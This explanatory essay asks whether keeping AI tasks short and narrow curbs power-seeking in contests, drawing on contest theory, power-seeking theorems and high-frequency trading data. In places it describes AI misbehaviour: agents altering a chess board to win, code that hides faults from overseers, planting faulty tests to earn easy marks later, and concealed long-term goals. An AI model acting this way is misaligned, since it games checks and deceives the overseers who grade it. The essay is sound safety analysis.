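# Competitive and zero-sum tasks for AI: whether limits on scope and horizon reduce power-seeking when advantage over a rival is the product

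## What is a task whose product is advantage over a rival?

When the product of a task is advantage over a rival, how much work is enough depends on what the rival does. A lawyer trying to win a lawsuit over a contract has no fixed stopping point, because a brief that would beat a careless opponent may lose to a good one. A translator putting the same contract from German into English does have a fixed standard to meet. She can stop once the English text carries the same meaning, and nobody is working to make the translation fail.

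The product of a competitive task is *relative advantage*, which means doing better than a particular rival rather than reaching a fixed standard. Trading, negotiation, market competition, litigation, security work and military planning all include many such tasks. Firms and governments can now give much of this work to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out many steps with software tools. AI safety researchers have long worried that a capable agent will gather resources, information and control, because these help with almost any goal. One common remedy is to keep each task small and short, but it is unclear whether this works when the task is to beat a rival.

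The *scope* of a task is the set of actions, targets and resources it permits. Its *horizon* is how far into the future outcomes count towards success. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the *deployer* is the firm or state that puts the agent to work and sets its limits. They are often the same party.

### From pure to mixed rivalry

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, calls the extreme case *zero-sum* (or constant-sum, which is equivalent for most purposes). The two sides' payoffs add up to the same total whatever they do, so $u_A + u_B = c$. In chess, for example, the players always divide one point. In a *general-sum* situation the total varies, so both sides can gain or both can lose.

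Whether a task is zero-sum depends partly on what the principal asks for. Suppose shops A and B each earn 10 a week, and A can start a price war that would cost A 3 and B 5. If A's owner wants profit, she leaves prices alone. If she wants the largest possible lead over B, $x_A - x_B$, she starts the war, because it raises her lead from 0 to 2. When both owners want a lead, their payoffs always sum to zero, although the shops' earnings do not.

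Much competitive work is also a *contest*, in which parties spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize. The prize may have a fixed size, but the parties lose what they spend whether or not they win. The table orders six activities from nearly pure rivalry to the most mixed. The order is a judgment, and a particular task can be much more or less mixed than its row indicates.

| Activity | Where one side gains at the other's expense | What keeps the rivalry from being pure |
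|---|---|---|
| Short-term trading | Profit on a bet about a price comes from whoever took the other side | Some traders will gladly pay to get rid of a risk |
| Security | An intruder's access is the defender's loss of control | A break-in can cost the defender far more than the intruder gains |
| Military planning | Ground that one army holds, the other army lacks | Both sides lose from an escalation that neither wanted |
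| Litigation | Damages move money from one party to the other | A settlement saves both parties the cost of a trial |
| Market competition | Market shares always add up to 100 per cent | The market can grow, and customers gain from lower prices |
| Negotiation | Each dollar on the price leaves one pocket for the other | A later delivery date in return for a lower price can leave both sides better off |

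### Convergent subgoals, and how much they predict

A *convergent subgoal* is an intermediate aim that helps with most final goals. An agent that runs a café and an agent that searches for a new drug have unrelated final goals, but both do better with more money and information, and both fail if switched off early. A task's *instrumental pressure* is how strongly it rewards acquiring resources, information, access or control as a means to finishing it. Translating a contract exerts little instrumental pressure, because a good dictionary helps but a second one hardly adds anything.

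Philosophers disagree about how much the general idea predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proved a version of it. In his model, an agent chooses between two branches of a decision tree. Each branch leaves open a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent could still bring about, and an agent has more power when that set is larger. To represent near-total ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one branch offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more, the agent is more likely to take the branch with the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent takes that branch with probability 1.

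Real choices rarely look like that, since most open some options and close others. Tarsney also proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what the random agent will do. An example with four outcomes shows why. A "veto" branch lets the agent strike out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely, while a "boost" branch lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one has an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is happy with only one outcome has 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Predicting which branch an agent will prefer therefore requires knowing something about its goals. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict rather little in a world of many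 competing powers like the present one.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, is more sceptical. He separates three claims that the usual argument treats as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about AI designers, when what matters is the outcome of the choices those designers will actually make.

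Both doubts are good objections to the general thesis, but they have less force against a claim about competitive tasks. Tarsney's negative result depends on ignorance of the agent's goal, and a deployer who orders an agent to beat a named competitor removes much of that ignorance. Tarsney also suggests, though he leaves the formal treatment open, that power is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, because one side gets its way only if the other cannot prevent it. Thorstad's point about designers is a reason to look at the targets deployers actually set, and some deployers set targets under which a rival's weakness counts as success. His bank example still shows that a task can exert strong instrumental pressure on a system that has been given, or has learned, good reasons to resist it.

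### The case for short tasks

In November 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman made the case for short tasks in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue against the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems with aims of their own overpower humanity. They argue that for this to happen, capable AI with long-term goals must not only exist but also be so much better in several key domains that a company or country using only AI with short-term goals would fall badly behind.

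Barak and Edelman compare a firm that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to a firm run and staffed entirely by AI. If the all-AI firm has no great edge, people can keep the long-term decisions for themselves and still get most of what AI offers. Barak and Edelman expect the edge to be small, mainly because the world is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model is far more accurate than a rule of thumb a few days ahead, but barely more accurate much further out, and they think the same is true of business strategy. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees average 6.7 and medical doctors 7.4, although the executives earn about three times as much. This is weak evidence, because the test covers only some of the abilities a chief executive needs, and the high pay could equally mean that small differences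 in ability are worth a lot.

Their argument about training is stronger. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards. If the reward comes only after $H$ steps, the system can hit a dead end at any step along the way. If the chance of that is 1 per cent per step, about 37 per cent of attempts survive 100 steps, and about one in 23,000 survives 1,000. The useful signal therefore shrinks exponentially as the horizon $H$ grows.

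In the part of the essay most relevant to power seeking, an AI programmer earns a reward for each module that passes its tests, and it also writes the tests for its own later modules. It could plant a faulty test now, accept a low mark, and collect easy marks later. Barak and Edelman consider this worry unfounded because training rewarded the system for each task separately, never for the sum. Their argument leads to the claim this report tests, that an AI system has little reason to seek power if its work consists of short tasks that can each be graded separately. Anything it acquires would be worth nothing to it after the grade. Barak and Edelman add in a footnote that short training episodes might still produce long-term goals by accident, but that avoiding this looks easier than aligning a system built to pursue long-term goals.

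Barak and Edelman's examples of short-term goals include competitive tasks, such as winning a chess game and picking stocks for next week's return. But they also describe short-term work as a product that can "stand and be evaluated on its own merits". A bridge design fits that description because an engineer can test it against a load, while a chess move is good or bad only against an opponent's replies. A short task like chess therefore rewards gaining an advantage over the opponent.

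Several reader comments on the essay matter more for competitive work than for the programming examples that prompted them.

- **Grading tends to stretch.** An overseer who runs the AI's code and watches the results learns more than one who only reads it, but also rewards code that hides trouble from the logs. When overseers discover the tampering weeks later and train against it, they favour systems that do not tamper, or systems that tamper in ways nobody will notice even weeks later. The defence was that firms pay for their own AI's misconduct, as they pay for a dishonest employee, and so have every reason to fix the problem properly. That is plausible for shoddy code. It is less so in a contest, where the party that pays for hidden misconduct is often the rival.
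- **Good behaviour on short tasks proves little about goals.** A system that picked up an unrelated long-term goal in training would have reason to perform well on every task, so that further training leaves the goal alone. The defence was that this would have to happen very consistently to make long-term systems dominant.
- **Resources keep their value in an unpredictable world.** An agent that cannot forecast the next decade can still expect money and technology to be useful in it.
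- **Some short goals are hard to state.** One reader asked how a group with short-term AI would define "prevent hacking" in a cyberwar against a long-term AI. Barak answered that hacking is well specified, since people catalogue vulnerabilities and can check whether an exploit works. This seems right for attack. Checking that no exploit exists is much harder.
- **A small edge may be enough.** If long-term systems were only as much better as a 50 per cent increase in computing power would make them, almost everyone might still adopt them.

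### Task length since 2022

When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and simple settings. It has since driven large gains in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The usual measure of task length is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert would need for a task on which the AI has a given chance of success, usually 50 per cent.

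On the first version of this measure, GPT-3.5, a March 2022 model, had a horizon of 36 seconds. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led with about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and its successor, Opus 4.6, soon reached about twelve hours (95 per cent interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. By then, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months.

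These numbers need careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates derived from METR's measure with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found internally and 41 times Google's. Models also remain weaker at judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful.

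The weakness at judgment fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would do best where someone can grade the product. But more work now fits into one gradable task. A week of expert work is enough to probe a company's network or prepare a serious opening position in a lawsuit. METR's figures are weak evidence of how well agents do such work against an opponent who adapts, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

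### Three horizons

METR's figure measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people. It does not measure how far ahead an agent plans or how long it runs, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The claim about short tasks involves three other horizons, which can differ widely in the same piece of work.

The *task's* horizon is the time until the outcomes that count, which is a few days for a court motion due on Friday. The *agent's* horizon is how far into the future its own choices are aimed, which depends on its training and on what it carries over from one task to the next. The *principal's* horizon is how far ahead the person or organisation using the agent is looking. The company behind Friday's motion, for example, may want to keep a competitor out of its market for ten years.

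Barak and Edelman infer the agent's horizon from the task's, and most of the replies attack that inference. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how an AI with short-term goals could serve a person with a long-term one. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI proposes one step at a time and aims only at the reward for that step. If the person can recognise good steps they couldn't have invented, the steps may well add up to the billion. Carlsmith thinks this is quite a bit safer than an AI that itself aims at the billion, because the system's short-term goal gives it little use for lasting power. He grants that people may be unable to tell good steps from bad ones, or to build systems with only short-term goals. He also grants that the method may lose out to systems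 trained directly on long-term goals, and he expects strong incentives to train those.

Much of the safety in Carlsmith's example comes from the person who approves the steps and wants them to be legal and ethical. A principal in a contest may approve a step because it takes data, suppliers or access away from a rival. Control then accumulates in the principal's hands, even though every task is short and the agent has no long-term plans. This is *principal-directed power seeking*, in which the principal orders the acquisition rather than the agent choosing it. A deadline shortens the task, and separate grading may shorten the agent's horizon if training works as Barak and Edelman expect, but the principal can still use a thousand finished tasks in a ten-year campaign.

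## How does a rival change what a limited task rewards?

Suppose an agent needs 30 units of computing time to translate a contract to the required standard. A 31st unit is worthless, so the agent has no reason to seek one.

Now let two agents compete for a prize, and let each one's chance of winning equal its share of the total effort. If one buys $x$ units of effort and the other buys $y$, the first wins with probability

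$$p = \frac{x}{x+y}$$

Economists call this a *Tullock contest*, after Gordon Tullock, who studied it in 1980. Corchón's 2007 survey, *The theory of contests*, applies contest models to lawsuits, wars, lobbying and bids for contracts. Effort means legal fees in a lawsuit and the cost of an army in a war.

If the prize is worth 100 and the rival has bought 25 units, a 31st unit raises an agent's chance of winning from 54.5 to 55.4 per cent, so that unit is worth about 0.8. Even the 131st unit is worth about 0.1. Each further unit is worth less, but never zero, so when the agent should stop buying depends on what a unit costs.

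### How much is worth spending

Let the prize be worth $V$ and let each unit cost 1. The first player's expected profit is $Vx/(x+y) - x$. Buying more pays until the next unit adds exactly what it costs, which happens when

$$\frac{Vy}{(x+y)^2} = 1$$

Two identical players spend the same amount, so $x = y$, the left side becomes $V/(4x)$, and each spends $V/4$. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own spending. With $V = 100$, each player spends 25, wins half the time and nets 25 on average. Each would average 50 if neither spent anything, but then either one could win for certain by spending a cent.

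With $n$ players competing for a prize worth $V$, each spends $(n-1)V/n^2$. If ten players compete for a prize worth 100, each spends 9, for a total of 90, and keeps 1 on average.

As a rival spends more, the best reply first rises and then falls. If the rival spends $y$, the best reply is to spend $\sqrt{Vy} - y$. With $V = 100$, that is 16 against a rival who spends 4, 25 against one who spends 25, 16 against one who spends 64, and nothing against one who spends 100.

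### What cheaper effort does

If a unit of effort costs $c$ instead of 1, each of two equal players buys $V/(4c)$ units. The table shows what happens when $c$ falls tenfold, as it might when AI agents replace expensive professionals.

| | Unit cost 1 | Unit cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: units used | 30 | 30 |
| Translation: money spent | 30 | 3 |
| Contest: units bought by each player | 25 | 250 |
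| Contest: money spent by each player | 25 | 25 |
| Contest: each player's chance of winning | 50% | 50% |

The translator's client saves 27. The contestants save nothing, and they end up with ten times the effort and the same odds.

Both players would still be unwise to ignore the cheaper method. If only one player's costs fall, that player buys about 83 units to the rival's 8 and wins 91 per cent of the time. Its average profit rises from 25 to about 83, while the rival's drops below 1. The rival would then gain by adopting the method too, which would return both players' average profit to 25.

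With unit costs $c_1$ and $c_2$, the first player's profit works out as

$$V\left(\frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}\right)^2$$

Only the ratio of the two rivals' costs of effort matters here, so multiplying a rival's cost by ten helps a competitor exactly as much as dividing its own by ten. Corchón lists sabotage among the things that "effort" can stand for in these models. By contrast, a translator who has to meet a fixed standard gains nothing when another translator's computer breaks down.

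Real players may not do what a contest rewards. In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than the equilibrium amount, perhaps because they enjoy winning or care about beating the others. There is hardly any evidence on how AI systems behave in contests. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, counted fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, but found none on Tullock contests or on all-pay auctions, in which the losers pay their bids too.

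### The case for bounds

Contest theory also gives some good reasons to think limits can work. The simplest is that the prize caps what is worth spending. Nobody profits from spending more than 100 to win 100, and in equilibrium players stop well short of that. A dispute over a small invoice may justify one more hour of research, but not taking over the court. If a deployer keeps the prizes small, the pressure to acquire resources should stay small, even with a determined rival.

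Spending falls further if effort gets more expensive the more of it a player uses. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the share of the prize that $N$ equal players spend when cost rises with the $\gamma$-th power of effort:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{N-1}{N}$$

If doubling the effort quadruples the cost ($\gamma = 2$), two players together spend a quarter of the prize instead of half, and even an unlimited number of players would spend only half. This cost assumption probably fits people better than software, because a lawyer's fourteenth hour of work in a day is worse than her fourth, whereas a second copy of an agent costs about as much as the first.

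Another advantage of short contests is a tighter limit on the rivals' total effort. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies contests made up of several battles, such as a best-of-seven series, and proves that total expected effort stays below the value of the prize. One reason is that players who fall behind become discouraged and try less hard. The upper bound on effort is lowest when a contest can end after very few battles, and it rises towards the full value of the prize as the shortest possible contest gets longer.

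Unequal rivals also spend less. In the example where one player's costs were a tenth of the other's, the two together spent about 17, compared with 50 for equal players. With more than two players, weak ones may not compete at all. Corchón's formula implies that a third player spends nothing if its costs are at least twice those of each of two equal rivals.

Finally, some contests have a closed set of moves. A chess engine receives a position and returns a legal move. It can gain pieces and control of the centre, but no legal move rents another server or reads the opponent's preparation, and captured pieces are useless once the game is over. Chess is the best argument that scope can matter more than rivalry, because it is completely zero-sum and yet an engine restricted to legal moves can acquire nothing outside the game. If a deployer could restrict moves as tightly in a negotiation or a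 lawsuit, the opponent's presence would matter much less.

### Where the bounds fail

Spending is limited by what winning is worth to the principal, which can be far more than the task's own stakes. If a contract is worth 100 and also gives the winner an advantage worth 900 in later bids, two bidders who both take those later bids into account will spend 250 each instead of 25, even if the current bid is due within days.

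A principal who wants a lead, like the shop owner who starts a price war, raises the cap in another way. She counts the prize twice, once for winning it and once for keeping it from her rival. If two players both try to maximise their lead, each spends $V/2$, so together they spend the full value of the prize.

In some contests this happens even when the players only want profit. In *Search Contests* (2026), players pay to draw candidates at random, decide when to stop, and compete on the quality of what they found. When the prize is fixed and draws are cheap enough, the players' total expected spending on search equals the prize, so if each draw costs a tenth as much, they make ten times as many. AI laboratories search in a similar way when they tune model architectures, although their prize grows with the quality of the result and more than one of them can profit.

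**Costs to third parties.** The most serious failure occurs when outsiders bear part of the cost, because the prize limits only what the players themselves spend. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1, of which the player pays 0.1 and outsiders pay 0.9. Each player then chooses as if effort cost a tenth as much, and buys 250 units. Together the players spend 50, which is half the prize of 100, but outsiders pay another 450, bringing the total cost to 500.

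Research funding is a real contest that creates this kind of burden, because applicants write the proposals and other researchers have to review them. The Research on Research Institute found that applications to 12 funders were on average 57 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142 per cent. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* reports that early figures for 2026 suggest even faster growth.

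ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the timing of the rise in proposals suggests that AI contributed, but it doesn't show how much. James Wilsdon, executive director of the Research on Research Institute, thinks generative AI probably accounts for a significant part. In the institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* he warns that funding and review will collapse unless funders find new ways to manage demand and assess quality. Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools* found that success rates for some calls in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, had dropped as low as 2 per cent, though AI was only one of several causes. When an applicant sends in a second proposal, the work of reading it falls mostly on other people.

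Online competitions have a similar problem. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, competition rose sharply on Kaggle, which hosts data-science contests, and on Freelancer, where people compete for paid work. Platforms can evaluate far fewer entries by admitting only a shortlist of contestants, but that may not make the contest less intense. In the paper's model, when costs are proportional to performance, the contestants' total performance is the same whatever the length of the shortlist.

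AI may also increase the number of players. In a version of the Tullock contest with free entry, Corchón assumes that people join as long as competing pays better than productive work. For a prize of 100, two players enter if productive work pays 25, and ten enter if it pays 1. A firm may give up very little by running one more copy of an agent, compared with the day's wages a person gives up to compete.

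Unequal rivals spend less than equal ones, but each of two equal rivals has an incentive to become the stronger one. A tenfold cut in its own costs would raise a player's profit from 25 to about 83, so the player should be willing to pay up to about 58 for that cut before the contest begins. High-frequency traders, for example, invest in faster connections to win races that last microseconds. The stronger player also ends up with more resources even though it spends less money, because it buys about 83 units of effort instead of 25. If its advantage comes from better data or exclusive access to a supplier, it will probably keep that advantage in the next contest.

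Few competitive tasks limit players to a fixed set of moves, as chess does. A litigator can look for another witness, and a trader can buy another source of data. Even in chess, the rules limit the engine's moves but don't stop its owner from buying faster hardware before the match. And a rule against illegal moves doesn't restrain an AI if the software allows them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a report in which AI agents told to beat a strong chess engine occasionally altered the board instead.

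### Power in constant-sum games

Stavrianos, in a project supervised by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, proved a result about how much power the players of a constant-sum game can have between them. A player's power is the highest payoff it could expect by changing its own play while everyone else carried on as before. (If the player might have any of several goals, its power is the average over those goals.)

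In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players, A and B, each show one side of a coin. A gets one point if the sides match, and B gets the point if they differ. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose both players always show heads. A wins every round, so its power is 1. But B could also win every round by switching to tails, so B's power is also 1 and the sum is 2. If A instead shows heads 80 per cent of the time and B chooses at random, B could win 80 per cent of the rounds by always showing tails, and A could win at most half, so the sum is 1.3. If both choose at random, neither can win more than half the rounds, and the sum is 1.

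Stavrianos's theorem generalises this. If the payoffs always add up to $c$, the players' powers add up to at least $c$, and to exactly $c$ only in a Nash equilibrium. This is because each player's best possible payoff is at least as large as its actual payoff, and the actual payoffs add up to $c$. The two totals are equal only if every player is already doing as well as it can. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them.

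The alignment researcher Adam Shimi replied that this mostly restates the obvious, since playing better in a zero-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner answered that he had expected the total to stay constant however the players played, and had not believed the theorem at first. Shimi then viewed it a little more favorably. Another reader found it odd that total power is greatest when everybody plays badly. For example, when two players have only one point to share, they have twice as much combined power if both always show heads as they do if both play perfectly.

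Shimi's objection seems right about the theorem itself, which follows almost directly from the definition of power, but the theorem still has a useful consequence for limited tasks. When both sides play well, neither can gain by choosing differently among its existing moves. Any further advantage has to come from changing the game, such as by adding a new move, getting better information or weakening the opponent. Better players may therefore have more reason to go beyond a task's limits than poor players, who can still improve a lot within them.

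Current language models play some of these games well. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found that they came close to the equilibrium in matching pennies. Their performance may partly reflect what they have read. Teo argues that models reproduce the textbook solutions of well-known games, so their skill may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

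The same models varied widely in games where, as in a Tullock contest, both sides can gain from restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation in that game ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Training clearly affects how models play these games, and a model need not do what the payoffs reward.

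Affonso's results also show that a short horizon can remove a reason for restraint. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds, but never cooperated in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round.

Turner later added a warning to Stavrianos's post that rewards shape a system during training but do not specify the goals it ends up with. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a small test to his earlier doubts about power seeking. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. However, a chat answer is weak evidence about what an agent does in the middle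 of a task, and the excesses that a contest rewards are usually less obvious than giving everyone tumours. For example, one more demand for documents can look like diligence even if its main purpose is to exhaust the other side.

### Planning horizons in a maze

The arguments so far concern scope and resources more than horizon. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) tests the effect of horizon directly with two simulated agents in a maze of 31 cells, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human agent first learns how best to pursue each of many random goals. Harris and simonsdsuo then freeze its behaviour and train the AI agent against it, again for many random goals. The two agents' goals are unrelated, so neither is trying to beat the other.

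They measured the power of a position as the average future reward an agent could expect from there across its possible goals. The horizon depends on a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward once for every step the agent must wait. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a reward two steps away counts for 1 per cent of its value, while at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 per cent.

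Short-sighted agents had the most power at nearby junctions, where they could move in several directions. For far-sighted agents, central positions in the maze mattered more. In both cases, the human agent tended to have less power when the AI agent was well placed. In one comparison at the short horizon, the human agent's power in the same cell fell from 0.680 to 0.653 when the AI agent moved from a corridor to a junction. The effect was small, but the two agents' powers were negatively correlated across the maze.

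Harris and simonsdsuo then barred the agents from occupying the same cell, which allowed them to block each other. The table gives the correlation in each case, where $-1$ means perfectly opposed interests and 0 means no relation.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

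The rule made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both preferred to keep out of each other's way, but it made far-sighted agents more opposed, because the AI agent could now trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. The AI's power was greatest in the positions that let it do this. This advantage appeared rather abruptly somewhere above $\gamma = 0.9$, which surprised Harris and simonsdsuo.

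These results give some support to short horizons, since only the far-sighted AI benefited from controlling the other agent's movements. But the short-sighted agents' interests were no less opposed. The correlation was the same for both horizons when blocking was possible, and the short-sighted pair was more opposed when it was not.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to real competition. Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples chosen from hundreds of experiments, not on a systematic study. The human agent in the maze cannot adapt to the AI, whereas a real rival would. The AI's built-in dominance brings the maze close to the case of near-absolute power, where Tarsney expects such results to be most predictive.

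The rewards are artificial too. Each depends on the positions of both agents, so whenever one agent moves, the rewards available to the other change at random. Some of the measured opposition may come from that design. The experiments also measured how valuable different positions were, not whether an agent sought control.

A contest would presumably make the opposition stronger, because the agents' goals would conflict from the start. In an earlier experiment on a 3-by-3 grid, the agents' powers had a correlation of about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated, and the opposition disappeared only when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. Harris and simonsdsuo did not report a maze experiment with directly opposed goals. Neither agent could buy anything, recruit help or leave the maze, so the experiments give no evidence about what an agent might acquire outside its task.

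## Do short horizons limit high-frequency trading?

High-frequency trading firms use computers that decide within a tiny fraction of a second whether to buy or sell, and they seldom hold what they buy for long. Their algorithms have some of the shortest horizons in any competitive task, but unlike the agents in the maze, the firms can buy things that help them win. If short tasks gave a competitor little reason to acquire resources, these firms would need little beyond ordinary computers.

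The cleanest case is *latency arbitrage*, in which traders profit by reacting fastest to news that everyone can see. (Latency is delay.)

### One race

Most stock exchanges keep a list of standing offers and process new messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Many of the offers come from *market makers*, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Suppose a market maker is offering 400 shares of a fund at £10.00 each.

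1. The price of a related futures contract jumps in another city. The fund's shares are now worth £10.005, so the £10.00 offer is *stale*.
2. Six firms' computers detect the jump at practically the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and five rivals send orders to buy at £10.00. They mark these orders "immediate or cancel", so an order that cannot be filled at once expires.
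3. The exchange processes whichever message arrives first. If it is a rival's order, the rival pays £4,000 for shares worth £4,002. The other four orders expire, and the cancellation is too late.

If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker loses five times out of six. With $N$ firms, it loses $(N-1)/N$ of the time, as Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) point out in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*. Market makers recover the loss by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and other investors pay for it. Nobody in the race has private information. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim blame the exchange's rules, which require someone to be first even when everyone reacts at once.

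Public trading records leave out failed orders, so for years researchers could see who won a race but not that anyone had lost it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used a legal request to get every message that firms and the London Stock Exchange sent each other about FTSE 350 shares, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

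Each of the 100 largest stocks had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), enough time for light to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

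The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races lost money if the shares are valued a second later. But races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in those 100 stocks. Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the wins and 87 per cent of the losses. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, Aquilina and colleagues put the total at stake at about $5 billion a year.

### Newer measurements

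The London messages date from the autumn of 2015, so the $5 billion estimate is eleven years old, and the business has changed a good deal since.

The closest thing to a replication comes from Tokyo. Ohyama, Fukuyama and Kakushichi (2022), in *Impact of Speed Competition in High Frequency Trading (HFT)*, applied a similar method to about 4,000 stocks over five days in September 2021, when all three were on the staff of Japan's securities watchdog. Races accounted for 22.8 per cent of trading value. The agreement with London is encouraging, but five days is a short sample and the two studies defined races differently. The Tokyo researchers also found that some market makers lost consistently, and worried that these firms might stop offering to trade. They saw no sign that slower investors were losing money because of the races, but the study was not designed to measure that.

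*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) examines more than a year of futures trading on the Chicago exchange CME and finds that the exchange often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. The paper does not estimate the value of the races or settle why the orders arrive so close together, and the public feed it uses does not record failed orders.

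The increase in speed is easier to see in cryptocurrency markets, which started out slower. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracked the delay between the first and second trade of an arbitrage. On Binance, a large crypto exchange, the most frequent delay for one common type of arbitrage fell from 70–80 milliseconds to 0–10, while the profit per arbitrage also fell. Competition probably explains this, although the study infers it from the timing and does not observe the traders who lost the race.

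### Where the pressure went

A faster connection that raises a firm's chance of winning a £2 race by one percentage point is worth 2p in that race. But London's 100 largest stocks had about 53,700 races a day, so the same percentage point was worth roughly £1,070 a day, or £270,000 over a year of 250 trading days. The firm can also use the same equipment to win races in other stocks and on other exchanges.

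Aquilina and colleagues list what firms have bought to trade faster: microwave links between financial centres, fibre-optic cables under the oceans, chips with the trading program built into the hardware, and sites next to exchanges or on their roofs. They think the most important purchase may be talented staff. In 2021 the press reported plans for dedicated satellite links. When every firm buys speed, each ends up roughly where it started, as in a Tullock contest between equals, but has to pay for the equipment.

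Exchanges have tried to limit some of these purchases, and traders have moved on to compete over whatever remained. *Insights into trading system dynamics*, a set of slides for traders from the German exchange group Deutsche Börse, describes how the group evened out the cables in its data centre to within 0.4 metres, or 2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), of the standard length. Nobody can buy a meaningfully shorter cable inside the building. But a later version of the slides explains that the group's network switches start forwarding a message as soon as the first bytes arrive, and those bytes reserve a place in the queue. Traders can therefore gain an advantage by starting to send an order before they know whether they have any reason to trade. In July 2020 the group's derivatives exchange, Eurex, set up an address to which traders could divert these false starts so that the network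 would discard them.

A French trading firm, Mosaic Finance, alleges that some rivals went further and sent millions of malformed data packets in advance that the exchange's counters missed. According to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, Mosaic's laboratory tests suggested the packets gained a firm up to 6.4 nanoseconds and made it four times as likely to be first. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports Mosaic's claim that other traders lost €75 million. Eurex denies the allegations, and a German court rejected Mosaic's lawsuit on procedural grounds without deciding who was right. Eurex planned to apply its limit of 30,000 messages a second per line to every packet from 20 April 2026, which it says only clarifies existing limits.

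### Has the short-horizon claim failed?

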